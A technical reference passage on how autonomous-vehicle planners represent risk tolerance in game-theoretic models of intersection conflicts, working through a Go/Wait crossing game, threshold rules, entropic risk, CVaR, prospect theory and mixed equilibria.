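# Risk tolerance in game-theoretic planning for autonomous vehicles at conflict points

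## The planning problem where two paths cross

When one vehicle turns left at an intersection and an oncoming vehicle turns right, both are heading into the same street, and one has to go first. Under New York's rules, the vehicle turning left should yield to the one turning right. An autonomous vehicle (AV) making the left turn needs a method for deciding whether to go or wait that accounts for the other driver's decision. Game theory is the mathematics of decisions that depend on each other, and some AV planners use it to model the encounter as a game between the two vehicles and compute a solution. That solution can depend on risk tolerance, meaning how much danger each side will accept in exchange for progress, and on what the planner's designers chose to count as a solution.

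Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2021), in *A taxonomy of strategic human interactions in traffic conflicts*, simulated this left-turn encounter on the map of a New York City intersection. They also describe two cases in which drivers negotiate even though the priority rule is clear. In one, the left-turning driver starts without priority, sees that the right-turning car is not giving way, and speeds up to avoid getting stuck in the middle of the intersection. In the other, the right-turning driver accelerates hard to discourage the left-turning driver, then eases off after that driver backs down.

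### Conflict points and right of way

A conflict point is a place where two lanes, or a lane and a crosswalk, cross or merge. The US Federal Highway Administration counts 32 potential conflicts where four roads meet: 16 where paths cross, 8 where they merge and 8 where they diverge. Excluding the diverging ones, since vehicles that are parting ways do not need the same piece of road next, leaves 24, not counting crosswalks. Drivers often avoid a crash by slowing down or stopping, so the North Carolina Department of Transportation associates each conflict point with both crash potential and delay potential, and a planner has to trade one against the other.

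Right of way is the priority that traffic rules give one road user at a conflict point. If everybody could tell who had it and respected it, there would be little need for game theory.

But telling who has the right of way can take judgement. Section 1141 of New York's traffic law (New York State Senate, *Vehicle turning left*, 2014) requires a left-turning driver to yield to an oncoming vehicle that is in the intersection or "so close as to constitute an immediate hazard", but it doesn't define "so close" by distance or time. Pennsylvania's *Online Driver's Manual* recommends a nine-second gap for a left turn from a minor street onto a major one, though the driver coming the other way may have a different gap in mind.

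Priority can also pass from one driver to the other during an encounter. Under section 21801 of the California vehicle code, reproduced in Justia's *2023 California Code*, a left-turning driver who has yielded and signalled may turn, and approaching drivers must then yield. Two people who know the code can therefore disagree about whether the turning driver has yielded enough.

A driver who has priority may still have to yield. Pennsylvania's manual states that the law never gives anyone the right of way but only specifies who must yield, and that if that person fails to yield, the others must still stop to avoid a crash. The US road safety agency NHTSA ends its ranked list of right-of-way rules with "When in Doubt, Bail Out", which overrides all the others.

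This is good advice for one driver, but if both drivers follow it, both stop. Sarkar and colleagues call this a deadlock, a momentary state in which each side waits to avoid a collision and someone has to break the tie. In their example, a pedestrian and a right-turning vehicle stop for each other at a crosswalk, until the pedestrian leaves the crosswalk and walks behind the vehicle. Another problem is that a driver who knows the other car will always yield has little reason to wait for it.

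### Where the decision sits in the vehicle

A middle layer of the AV's software decides whether to go or wait. *Solution Concepts in Hierarchical Games under Bounded Rationality* (Sarkar and Czarnecki, 2020) describes the usual stack. A route planner chooses the roads. A behaviour planner chooses the manoeuvre, such as turning now or waiting for the crossing car. A trajectory planner converts the manoeuvre into a path with a speed at every point, and a controller operates the steering, throttle and brakes. This stack resembles Michon's 1985 model of human driving, and one argument for it is that drivers judge risk differently at each level. For example, a driver may readily choose a busy route but be very careful when turning left at the end of it.

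Strategic planning here covers the next few seconds. Sarkar and Czarnecki set up a new game every second, with plans that extend five seconds into the future. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) also uses a five-second horizon for its strategic planner, in highway driving. This planner simplifies vehicle motion but keeps the mutual influence between the AV and the human driver. A tactical planner covers only the next half second, with detailed physics. The strategic planner gives the tactical planner a value for each situation the AV might reach, rather than a manoeuvre to carry out, and the tactical planner steers towards situations with high values.

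### Why predicting the others is not enough

Most AVs instead forecast where everyone else will go and then look for a path through the forecast. *INTERACT* (2026) describes the predominant order of work as perception, prediction, planning and control. This is fine for most driving, and *Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes current planners as nearly perfect in routine scenarios. They have trouble in dense city traffic, where a lane change or a merge may only work if another driver makes room.

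A forecast computed before the AV has a plan cannot include anyone making room for that plan. It treats the other vehicles as what Fisac and colleagues call "unalterable moving obstacles". Robots in crowds ran into this difficulty early. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) describes the freezing robot problem, in which the planner judges every way forward unsafe once the surroundings become complex enough, and the robot stops or makes pointless manoeuvres. The gap the robot needs may open only when it starts to move. As *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) recounts, earlier researchers argued that even perfect knowledge of each person's path leaves the robot frozen if it has no model of cooperation.

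The forecast can instead depend on the AV's plan, but this can cause the opposite problem. If the planner assumes the human will take the AV's path as given and adjust to it, cutting in always looks safe. Fisac and colleagues found that this assumption can produce undesirably aggressive driving.

*Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) compares both mistakes in simulation. Every planner used the same prediction model and optimiser, so that only the treatment of interaction differed, and the simulations varied how cooperative the other drivers were. In 20 runs of merging from an on-ramp, the planner that predicted first took 11.5 seconds on average, against 8.3 for the paper's own planner, and left about twice the distance to the other vehicle, but it still collided in 10% of runs. Three planners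 that let the forecast react to the AV's plan collided in 15 to 25% of runs because they overestimated how readily others would yield. The paper's own planner, which weighs several possible reactions to each candidate plan and favours plans that reveal the other driver's intention, had no collisions.

Their left-turn results are closer to the New York scene but harder to interpret. In 20 runs each, the predict-first planner deadlocked three times (15%) and collided once (5%), while their own planner deadlocked once (5%) and never collided. The three planners with reactive forecasts deadlocked in 10%, 20% and 30% of runs, so a reactive forecast evidently does not prevent freezing by itself.

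Treating other road users as part of the environment is simpler, takes less computation, and matches the information an AV has. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that an AV on the road has no direct access to anyone else's intentions or planned manoeuvres. But not knowing what another driver intends is a poor reason to assume that the AV's own movement has no effect on that intention.

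### Players, payoffs and solutions

A game consists of players, the actions available to each, and payoffs. The players are the road users whose choices affect one another. Sarkar and Czarnecki select them by conflict point. For a turning vehicle, they include every vehicle in a lane that conflicts with its own, and the vehicle directly ahead of each of those. Fisac and colleagues limit their game to one AV and one human because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

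A payoff is a number that rates an outcome for one player, and an outcome is a combination of all players' actions. In driving games, the payoff usually mixes safety, travel time and comfort, according to the survey by Lin and Tian (2025), *Scenario-based Decision-making Using Game Theory for Interactive Autonomous Driving*. A strategy is a player's rule for choosing actions. In a game with a single move, it can be as simple as "wait" or a random choice with set probabilities.

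A best response is the strategy that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does. In Lin and Tian's sample payoffs for a merge, yielding is dominant because it gives the vehicle 2 or 5, depending on what the other vehicle does, where accelerating would give it 1 or 3. A vehicle with those payoffs can yield without predicting the other vehicle's action. Lin and Tian add that dominant strategies are rare in realistic traffic. Without one, the AV's best choice depends on the other driver's choice, which in turn depends on what that driver expects the AV to do.

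Each player's best choice depends on the other's, so a solution concept is needed to specify which strategies count as the solution of the game. The best known is Nash equilibrium, in which each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. Other concepts have one player commit first while the other watches and responds, or limit how many steps ahead each player reasons about what the other expects. Which concept is appropriate depends partly on what each player can observe. Sarkar and Czarnecki give the example of an AV changing lanes in front of a human driver, who sees the move and then reacts to it. When an AV turns right on red as another car approaches, neither knows what the other is about to do, and Sarkar and Czarnecki treat the choices as simultaneous.

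All of this assumes that both parties know they are in a game. Sarkar and colleagues note that distraction or a blocked view can keep one of them from knowing, and that the AV may be unable to tell when this has happened. A pedestrian who keeps walking in front of a turning car may not have seen it, or may be counting on the driver to stop.

### The crossing game

A very small game is enough to compare the solution concepts. An AV and another driver approach a conflict point, and each chooses Go or Wait. Each cell of the table lists the AV's payoff first and the other driver's second.

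| | Other driver: Go | Other driver: Wait |
|---|---|---|
| AV: Go | −L, −5 | 3, 1 |
| AV: Wait | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

The numbers were invented for this reference as an illustration. Going while the other waits is the best outcome, worth 3. Waiting while the other goes is worth 1, because the conflict clears and the one who waited can follow. If both wait, they deadlock and each gets 0. The table leaves out right of way, which Sarkar and colleagues include in their simulation by subtracting 0.25 from the safety payoff of a player who violates it. In the table, the two players differ only in how they rate the outcome in which both go.

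That rating is the conflict loss, L. It measures the agent's aversion to a conflict, not how hard the vehicles would hit each other or whether they would collide at all, since one of them might brake in time. A small L means high risk tolerance. The other driver's L is always 5, while the AV's is 1 in its tolerant version, 5 in its middling version and 20 in its cautious version.

If the other driver goes, the middling AV gets 1 by waiting and −5 by going, so it should wait. If the other driver waits, the AV gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting, so it should go. Neither action is dominant. The best response in each case is the same when L is 1 or 20, so an AV that knew for certain what the other driver would do would act identically in all three versions.

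The three AVs can choose differently when they are uncertain what the other driver will do. Suppose an AV believes the other driver will go with probability p. Its expected payoff is 3(1 − p) − Lp for going and p for waiting, so going is better whenever p is below 3/(4 + L). This threshold is 60% for the tolerant AV, about 33% for the middling one and 12.5% for the cautious one. At a predicted p of 25%, the tolerant and middling AVs go and the cautious one waits.

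A planner that only predicts would stop at this comparison and take p as given. In a game, p reflects the other driver's decision, which depends on what that driver expects the AV to do and perhaps on what the driver believes about the AV's L. A change in the AV's risk tolerance can therefore change both the threshold and the probability compared with it. The question is which of these numbers changes what the AV does, and under which solution concept.

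## What risk tolerance means in a planner

In the crossing game, the AV's risk tolerance is a single number, the conflict loss L. To choose that number for a real planner, some designers weigh safety against progress, and others set a minimum level of safety. Both methods score one outcome at a time, such as "I turn and the other car speeds up", and neither requires its probability. Another option is a risk measure, which *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?* (Majumdar and Pavone, 2017) describes as a mapping from a random cost to a real number. The entropic risk measure, conditional value at risk and cumulative prospect theory all work this way, and ordinarily take probabilities as input.

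### Weighing safety against progress

Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki (2023), in *Revealed Multi-Objective Utility Aggregation in Human Driving*, describe each outcome of an encounter with two numbers, one for safety and one for progress. In their taxonomy paper, Sarkar and colleagues get the safety number from the smallest gap between the two road users' trajectories, using an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The progress number rises linearly with the length of the trajectory, from 0 to 1. A weighted planner adds the two:

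score = w × safety + (1 − w) × progress

A low weight w on safety means high risk tolerance.

In a worked example from the 2023 paper, a driver wants to turn right while an oncoming car either speeds up or slows down. If the oncoming car speeds up, turning scores −0.9 for safety and 1 for progress, while waiting scores 0.5 and 0.1. With a weight of w on safety and 1 − w on progress, waiting is better when 0.5w + 0.1(1 − w) > −0.9w + (1 − w), or when w is above about 0.39. A driver with a safety weight of 0.5 therefore waits, while a driver with a weight of 0.3 turns in front of the accelerating car.

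Changing w affects the score of every outcome, including waiting, whereas changing L affects only the outcome in which both go. Majumdar and Pavone also warn that adjusting a robot's costs until it looks careful enough, which they call "cost function hacking", can make the robot behave irrationally.

### Setting a minimum level of safety

With a weighted sum, extra progress can make up for lost safety however dangerous the situation already is. Lexicographic thresholding is meant to prevent this by putting the objectives in a fixed order, with safety first, so that progress counts only once safety reaches a set threshold. Traffic psychology offers some support for the idea. In several of its models, drivers compare the risk of each possible action with their own tolerance and stop caring about extra safety once the risk is within it.

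Sarkar and colleagues write the rule like this:

- if safety ≤ γ, score = safety
- if safety > γ, score = progress

Here γ is the safety aspiration, the level of safety that a driver demands before considering progress. The rule requires separate values for safety and progress, so it cannot be applied to a payoff like the 3 or −5 in the crossing game, which already combines them.

The meaning of γ depends on the paper. In the taxonomy paper, γ is the risk tolerance, and safety sets the score when safety is at or below −γ. In *Generalized dynamic cognitive hierarchy models for strategic driving behavior* (Sarkar, Larson and Czarnecki, 2021) and the 2023 paper, γ is the safety aspiration. The same fairly careful driver therefore has a γ of −0.5 in the taxonomy paper and 0.5 in the other two.

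### Where the threshold rule goes wrong

The rule has a flaw, which shows up in the 2023 paper's own right-turn example. The following calculation is this reference's, not the paper's.

Suppose a driver has a safety aspiration of 0.5 and the oncoming car slows down. Turning has a safety of 0.2, which is below the aspiration, so its score is its safety, 0.2. Waiting has a safety of 0.8, which is above the aspiration, so its score is its progress, 0.1. The driver therefore turns, even though only waiting meets the safety aspiration.

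This happens because the rule compares a safety score with a progress score as if they were on the same scale. In this example, every aspiration from 0.2 to just under 0.8 gives the wrong answer. The error tends to favour going, because waiting makes little progress and so gets a low score as soon as it is safe enough.

In the 2021 papers, the flaw affects only drivers with an aspiration of 0.5, or −0.5 in the taxonomy's coding. Both papers use five types of driver, from −1 to 1 in steps of 0.5, and neither allows negative progress. With an aspiration of 0 or lower, an action that misses the aspiration scores 0 at best, so it cannot beat one that meets it. With an aspiration of 1, no action exceeds the threshold, so the driver ranks every action by safety. The affected type is still one in five, and the 2023 paper uses the same rule to estimate real drivers' aspirations on a continuous scale.

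Adding a constant to the progress of every outcome that clears the threshold would repair this. If safety and progress both lie between −1 and 1, adding 2 gives each of those outcomes a score of at least 1, which no outcome that misses the threshold can beat. Waiting then scores 2.1 and turning still scores 0.2. If the driver knows what the other car will do, only the ranking matters, so a constant of 20 would work equally well. But if the driver averages over several possibilities, the constant acts as a penalty for missing the threshold, and its size affects the decision.

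The method that Sarkar and colleagues cite as their source doesn't have this problem. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Li and Czarnecki, 2018) starts from an older algorithm that caps each action's safety value at the threshold and compares the capped values first. With a threshold of 0.5, turning keeps its value of 0.2 and waiting drops from 0.8 to 0.5, so the planner chooses waiting without comparing progress. If both actions had cleared the threshold, they would have tied at 0.5 and the planner would have chosen between them by progress.

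Li and Czarnecki then replace the fixed threshold with a margin, because the values their neural network learns are too inaccurate for a fixed threshold. The driver considers only actions whose safety is within the margin of the safest available action's. Turning is 0.6 less safe than waiting in the example, so a driver with a margin of 0.3 would rule it out. A margin is a different kind of risk tolerance from a threshold, because when every option is dangerous, a driver with a fixed threshold takes the safest one, while a driver with a margin may take a slightly more dangerous one to save time.

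### One gamble and the entropic risk measure

The remaining representations apply to a spread of possible outcomes, so we use a simple gamble to illustrate them. Suppose the middling AV from the crossing game, with an L of 5, believes there is a 10% chance that the other driver will go. Going then yields 3 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. To keep the arithmetic simple, let waiting yield 1 for certain, rather than 1 or 0 depending on the other driver. The expected value of going is 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 5 = 2.2, which is more than 1, so an AV that maximises expected value goes.

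The entropic risk measure gives extra weight to bad outcomes by means of an exponential. Brice, Henzinger and Thejaswini (2025), in *Finding equilibria*, define the entropic value of a random payoff X as

−(1/ρ) ln E[exp(−ρX)]

where E is the expected value and ρ is the risk parameter. The planner transforms each payoff with the exponential, averages the results using the probabilities, and converts the average back into payoff units with the logarithm. As ρ approaches 0, the result approaches the ordinary expected value.

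With ρ at 0.1, the average is 0.9 × exp(−0.3) + 0.1 × exp(0.5), or about 0.83, which converts back to a payoff of 1.84. The conflict has a 10% probability but contributes about 20% of that average. With ρ at 0.5, it contributes 86%, and the value of going drops below zero.

| Risk parameter ρ | −0.5 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropic value of going | 2.79 | 2.20 | 1.84 | 1.02 | −0.70 |
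| Choice, if waiting pays 1 | Go | Go | Go | Go | Wait |

The AV's choice changes just above ρ = 0.25. Everywhere else, a small change in ρ has no effect on what the AV does. Marthe, Bounan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Risk-sensitive Planning via Entropic Risk Measures*, prove a general version of this for a single agent making a series of decisions. The best plan stays the same over intervals of the risk parameter and changes only at a finite number of breakpoints. In randomly generated problems, each breakpoint almost surely changes the action in just one situation at one time step. An engineer could therefore make a large change to a planner's risk parameter and see no difference, then change it slightly more and see the vehicle behave differently at one conflict point.

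The breakpoint depends on the units of the payoffs. With ρ at 0.2, going is worth about 1.33 and the AV goes. If the designers double every payoff, so that going pays 6 or −10 and waiting pays 2, the situation on the road is the same, but going is now worth about −0.05 and the AV waits. This would not happen if multiplying all the costs by a positive number multiplied the risk by the same number. Majumdar and Pavone include that property among six that a sensible risk measure for robots should have, but the entropic measure lacks it. You therefore can't infer much about a planner from a risk parameter of 0.2 unless you also know its payoffs.

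Marthe and colleagues agree that the parameter is hard to interpret, but the entropic measure lets a planner work backwards from the last time step to the first, as it would with expected values. The common alternatives need a lot of extra computation to do this. Several planners for interacting vehicles use the entropic measure, including the one in *Game-theoretic planning for risk-aware interactive agents* (Wang, Mehr and colleagues, 2020).

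As ρ grows without limit, the value of going falls toward its worst payoff, −5, and as ρ goes to minus infinity, it rises toward the best, 3. Brice and colleagues point out that an agent this pessimistic or optimistic only needs to know which outcomes are possible, not how likely each one is. Majumdar and Pavone doubt that the pessimistic extreme is practical, since a car whose goal was never to crash would stay in the garage.

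### Conditional value at risk

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average payoff over the worst fraction α of outcomes. It is easier to explain to a non-specialist than an exponential. With an α of 0.2, the planner judges an action by its average payoff in the worst 20% of outcomes.

In the gamble, the worst 20% of outcomes consists of the 10% in which both vehicles go, worth −5, and another 10% without a conflict, worth 3. Their average is −1, so the AV waits. For any α of at least 0.1, the average over the worst fraction α of outcomes is 3 − 0.8/α. This equals the value of waiting, 1, when α is 0.4, so the AV goes if α is above 0.4 and waits if it is below. When α is 1, the average is the expected value, 2.2. Below 0.1, the average includes only the conflict, so it stays at −5.

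Doubling the payoffs leaves the flip at 0.4, because CVaR has all six of Majumdar and Pavone's properties. Value at risk, a related measure, does not have all six. It is the payoff at the edge of the worst fraction of outcomes, and payoffs beyond that edge do not affect it. Majumdar and Pavone compare two sets of costs, one of which has a 20% chance of a cost of ten billion. That set rates better by value at risk at the 30% level, because its cost at the edge of the worst 30% is 0.01 lower.

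CVaR can be inconsistent over time, though. Majumdar and Pavone construct a decision problem in which a plan fails a CVaR limit at the start but meets it one step later, whatever the random outcome. An AV that replans every second might therefore reject a turn even though the turn is certain to meet the limit a second later. Applying CVaR one step at a time solves the problem, but the resulting number is harder to interpret.

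### Cumulative prospect theory

The measures described so far can serve as policies for an AV. Cumulative prospect theory, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1992, describes how people choose, so it is more useful for modelling the human driver.

Cumulative prospect theory measures payoffs as gains or losses from a reference point. People feel losses more strongly than gains of the same size, and they overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. *Risk Sensitivity in Markov Games and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ghaemi, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2024) plots the standard functions with example parameters. A gain of x counts as a gain of x^0.65, a loss of x counts as a loss of 2.6 × x^0.65, and a probability p counts as p^0.69 / (p^0.69 + (1 − p)^0.69)^(1/0.69). When there are several possible gains or losses, the weighting applies to cumulative probabilities,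 such as the chance of gaining at least a given amount.

With the reference point at 0, the driver treats the 90% chance of gaining 3 as 77% and the 10% chance of losing 5 as 17%. Going is then worth about 0.32 and waiting is worth 1, so the driver waits, although going has the higher expected value. Most of this caution comes from the loss-aversion coefficient of 2.6. If it were below about 1.2, the driver would go.

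Now suppose the driver has the right of way and regards a clear run as normal, which puts the reference point at 3. Waiting becomes a certain loss of 2, with a subjective value of −4.08. Going carries a 90% chance of losing nothing and a 10% chance of losing 8, with a combined subjective value of −1.71, so the driver goes. The parameters for loss aversion and probability weighting haven't changed, so prospect theory has no single parameter for risk tolerance. A planner that models drivers this way also needs each driver's reference point, which depends on what the driver feels entitled to.

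Tian, Sun and Tomizuka (2020), in *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games*, build prospect theory into a two-player navigation game. They restrict payoffs to positive numbers and set the reference point at zero, which makes the problem solvable but means that no outcome counts as a loss.

### Which way the numbers run

In this report, a higher risk tolerance always means a bolder planner. The literature has no shared convention, and raising a parameter with the same Greek letter can make the planner bolder in one paper and more cautious in another.

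| Parameter | Where it appears | A higher value means |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict loss L | the crossing game | more cautious |
| Weight w on safety | Sarkar and colleagues, 2023 | more cautious |
| Threshold γ | Sarkar and colleagues, taxonomy paper | bolder |
| Threshold γ | Sarkar and colleagues, cognitive hierarchy paper | more cautious |
| Entropic ρ | Brice and colleagues, formula | more cautious |
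| Entropic β | Marthe and colleagues; Ghaemi and colleagues | bolder |
| CVaR level α | Marthe and colleagues | bolder |
| CVaR level α | Ghaemi and colleagues | more cautious |

The two CVaR rows differ because Marthe and colleagues average the worst fraction α of payoffs, while Ghaemi and colleagues average the losses beyond the α quantile. A level of 0.1 in one convention corresponds to 0.9 in the other. Brice and colleagues assign positive entropic parameters to optimists in their abstract, but the formula in the body of the same paper makes players with positive parameters risk-averse.

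### Altruism

A driver who pushes ahead may simply not care about the other person. Psychologists describe this with social value orientation, an angle that measures how someone weighs their own outcome against other people's. *When Altruism Meets Autonomy* (2026) weights a vehicle's own outcome by the cosine of the angle and social welfare by the sine. An angle of zero is purely selfish, a positive angle is altruistic, and a somewhat negative one is competitive.

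Either cause can produce the same move in the crossing game. If the middling AV has an angle of about −29 degrees, with the other driver's payoff used as the measure of social welfare, its threshold for going rises from about 33% to 60%, the same as the tolerant AV's. If each AV estimates a 50% chance that the other driver will go, both go, the tolerant AV because a conflict lowers its utility only slightly and the middling AV because it gives the other driver's payoff negative weight.

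You could tell a risk-tolerant AV from an altruistic or competitive one by increasing what the other driver stands to lose. The risk-tolerant AV would not react, the altruistic one would become more careful, and the competitive one would become bolder.

Altruism can also look like boldness. Sarkar and colleagues' taxonomy includes a pedestrian who has the right of way and speeds up in front of a turning car to clear the way for it. To the driver, this pedestrian looks the same as one who speeds up because the danger doesn't bother them.

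*SocialDriveGen* (2025) makes a related criticism of one-dimensional scales for social value orientation. Such scales don't distinguish a selfish driver, who cares only about their own interests and so still has a reason to brake, from a reckless one, who doesn't care about their own interests or anyone else's.

### Decision noise

People also make mistakes. A common model is the quantal response, in which the probability of an action is proportional to exp(λ × its value), where λ is called the precision. A driver with high precision nearly always takes the better action, while a driver with zero precision is equally likely to take either one.

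Suppose the cautious AV, with an L of 20, believes there is a 25% chance that the other driver will go. Going is worth −2.75 and waiting is worth 0.25. The AV goes about 5% of the time with a precision of 1, and 43% of the time with a precision of 0.1. The tolerant AV would also go, because going is its better option, so you can't tell from seeing an AV go once whether it is cautious or tolerant.

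Watching the AV several times might show whether its bold moves come from noise or from risk tolerance. Noise causes timid mistakes as well as bold ones, so the noisy, cautious AV would also wait about 43% of the time when it knew the other driver was going to wait. Greater risk tolerance would not cause this hesitation.

Tian and colleagues' model uses prospect theory to determine the value of each action and a separate precision parameter to determine how reliably the agent takes the better one. In their cognitive hierarchy paper, Sarkar and colleagues warn that precision can become a catch-all for drivers' indifference between options, their uncertainty about how to balance several goals, and errors in the model.

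### Beliefs about the other driver

A single decision to go shows only that the driver's estimate of p, the probability that the other driver goes, was below a certain threshold. The tolerant AV goes when its estimate is 50% because it accepts a likely conflict, while the cautious AV goes when its estimate is 10% because a conflict seems unlikely. A planner that assumed both had the same estimate would infer the same risk tolerance for both, and would be badly wrong about one of them the next time the situation looked dangerous.

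For some risk measures, it is impossible to tell from one choice whether an AV is averse to risk or pessimistic about probabilities. Majumdar and Pavone give a theorem, covering CVaR among others, that the risk of an action equals its expected cost under the most pessimistic probabilities in a certain set. In the gamble, an AV that uses CVaR with an α of 0.4 and believes that a conflict has a probability of 10% values going at exactly 1, as does a risk-neutral AV that puts the probability at 25%. A designer who wants a more cautious vehicle can therefore either lower α or make the vehicle more pessimistic about other drivers.

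Estimating a driver's preferences from observed driving also depends on how the driver reasons. Sarkar and colleagues (2023) call this problem inherently under-specified because several combinations of preferences and reasoning can explain the same observation.

### Observed aggressiveness

Aggressiveness describes how someone drives, such as accelerating hard, speeding or cutting in, and risk tolerance is one possible cause of it. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (2022) infers risk tolerance from driving style, using a learned mapping from style to an entropic risk preference, so that its planner can adapt to the people around it.

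The inference can fail when waiting is dangerous. In the cognitive hierarchy paper, Sarkar and colleagues model an "accommodating" driver who prefers to wait but proceeds if no way of waiting meets the driver's safety aspiration. Suppose a driver has stopped partway through a left turn, and the safest way of waiting there has a safety of 0.5. An accommodating driver with an aspiration of 0.3 waits, but one with an aspiration of 0.7 proceeds, so the more safety-minded driver makes the bolder move. A "non-accommodating" driver, who prefers to proceed and needs only a low level of safety to do so, might make the same turn.

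## How risk tolerance acts in a Nash equilibrium

When the forecast is fixed, a lower conflict loss L makes an AV more willing to go. The effect of L is less direct in a Nash equilibrium, where the two strategies are best responses to each other. *Strategic Equilibrium* (Van Damme, 2002) gives the usual argument for Nash equilibrium: if a theory recommends a strategy to each player, and all the players know the theory, none of them should have a reason to choose a different strategy.

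### Two pure equilibria at every L

The crossing game has two pure equilibria, which involve no randomness. In the first, the AV goes and the other driver waits; the AV would lose 3 by waiting instead, and the other driver would lose 6 by going. In the second, the AV waits and the other driver goes; the AV would lose 1 + L by going instead, and the other driver would lose 3 by waiting. All these losses are positive when L is 1, 5 or 20, so the tolerant, middling and cautious AVs have the same two pure equilibria, and risk tolerance alone does not determine who yields.

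Neither equilibrium contains a conflict, so L affects how much the AV would lose by refusing to wait, but not whether it would lose.

*Multi-Player, Multi-Strategy Quantum Game Model for Interaction-Aware Decision-Making in Automated Driving* (2026) describes a planner that looks for a strictly dominant action and, if there is none, for pure Nash equilibria. In the crossing game, it would find no dominant action and two equilibria. Van Damme points out that the argument for Nash equilibrium only makes sense if the theory picks one equilibrium. If the AV and the other driver follow different equilibria, they both go or both wait.

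### When an equilibrium disappears

Extreme risk tolerance determines who yields. If L is below −1, the AV's payoff from a conflict is higher than its payoff from waiting for the other driver, so going is its dominant strategy, and the only remaining equilibrium is the one in which the AV goes first.

The threshold rule can produce the same preference as a negative L, even if no one sets L below zero. In Sarkar and colleagues' right-turn example, turning in front of an accelerating car has a safety of −0.9. That is safe enough for a driver with a safety aspiration of −1, who therefore compares the actions only by progress. Turning makes more progress than waiting whatever the oncoming car does, so turning is dominant. The driver prefers to turn because the rule ignores the conflict, not because the driver enjoys it.

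The threshold rule can also make waiting dominant, which no value of L can do. In the crossing game, an AV gets 3 by going and 0 by waiting if the other driver waits, however large L is. In the right-turn example, turning has a safety of only 0.2 even if the oncoming car slows down, so a driver with an aspiration of 0.2 or more always waits if the planner applies the threshold correctly. If both drivers were this careful, the only equilibrium would be for both to wait, and they would deadlock.

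In a cyclist example from *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), stopping is dominant for the AV, so the cyclist always rides on. If the car has a human driver instead, neither action is dominant, and the cyclist rides on only about 6% of the time in the model's mixed equilibrium.

### The mixed equilibrium

The crossing game has two pure equilibria and a mixed equilibrium, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. A player randomises only if both actions have the same expected payoff, so each player's probabilities must make the other indifferent between the two actions.

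Suppose the AV goes with probability q. The other driver then expects −5q + 3(1 − q) from going and q from waiting. These are equal when q is 1/3. The AV's own L doesn't appear in this calculation, so all three versions of the AV go a third of the time.

The other driver's probability of going, p, has to make the AV indifferent, so it equals the AV's threshold, 3/(4 + L).

| AV's conflict loss L | 1 | 5 | 20 |
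|---|---|---|---|
| AV goes | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Other driver goes | 60% | 33% | 12.5% |
| Both go | 20% | 11% | 4% |
| Both wait | 27% | 44% | 58% |
| AV's average payoff if the true loss is 5 | −0.20 | 0.33 | 0.75 |

Making the AV more cautious therefore has no effect on how often the AV goes, but it makes the other driver go less often, even though you would expect the other driver to take advantage of a cautious AV. A cautious AV is indifferent between going and waiting only if the chance of conflict is small. If the other driver went a third of the time, the cautious AV would always wait, and they would no longer be in a mixed equilibrium.

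The last row uses a conflict loss of 5 for every AV, whatever L it used for planning. The average payoff is then 1 − 2p, which is highest for the cautious AV. Even that AV gets less than the 1 it would get by yielding in a pure equilibrium. The other driver averages 1/3 in every column, which is also worse than yielding.

The paradox also arises only if the other driver knows the AV's L. If the other driver wrongly assumes every AV has moderate risk tolerance and goes a third of the time, the tolerant AV always goes and the cautious AV always waits, as intuition suggests.

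### When caution pays

In *The Effects of Risk Preferences in Mixed-Strategy Equilibria of 2×2 Games*, Engelmann and Steiner (2006) work out when risk aversion raises a player's average payoff in a mixed equilibrium. They hold the material payoffs fixed and vary only how the player values them. The crossing game fits this setup if the material loss from a conflict is 5 and L is the AV's valuation of that loss. The cautious AV then counts each unit of loss as four units, and the tolerant AV counts it as one fifth of a unit.

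Going is the riskier action for the AV, since it yields 3 or −5 while waiting yields 0 or 1. Engelmann and Steiner prove that when both payoffs of the safer action lie between those of the riskier one, as they do here, a player's risk aversion makes the opponent more likely to choose the move that gives the riskier action its higher payoff. The other driver therefore waits more often if the AV is risk-averse.

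Whether this helps the AV depends on what the AV is doing. If it goes, it wants the other driver to wait, but if it waits, it wants the other driver to go, because otherwise they deadlock. Engelmann and Steiner's condition for risk aversion to help is

a − b > (d − c) × (e − f)/(h − g)

In the crossing game, the other driver's choice changes the AV's payoff by a − b = 3 − (−5) = 8 when the AV goes and by d − c = 1 when it waits. The fraction compares the other driver's incentives. That driver gains e − f = 6 by waiting if the AV goes, and h − g = 3 by going if the AV waits, so the fraction is 6/3 = 2. The game meets the condition because 8 > 1 × 2.

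The cautious AV would no longer do better than the tolerant one if the other driver's conflict loss were above 23 instead of 5. The AV would then go less than a ninth of the time, so deadlock would be its main problem, and it would do better if the other driver went more often. For example, if the other driver's conflict loss were 50, the tolerant AV would average about 0.47 and the cautious AV about 0.23.

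Engelmann and Steiner calculate that risk aversion helps in more than three quarters of games with a mixed equilibrium and independently drawn payoffs, though in some of these games only a small amount of risk aversion helps. They assume that players use the mixed equilibrium whenever there is one. They also cite Strobel's 2001 analysis of chicken games, in which each player wants the other to back down, as in the crossing game. Strobel considered players who use the pure equilibria and found that evolution would favour ever more risk-loving players. Whether risk aversion helps drivers therefore depends on whether they actually use the mixed equilibrium.

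### Do drivers randomise?

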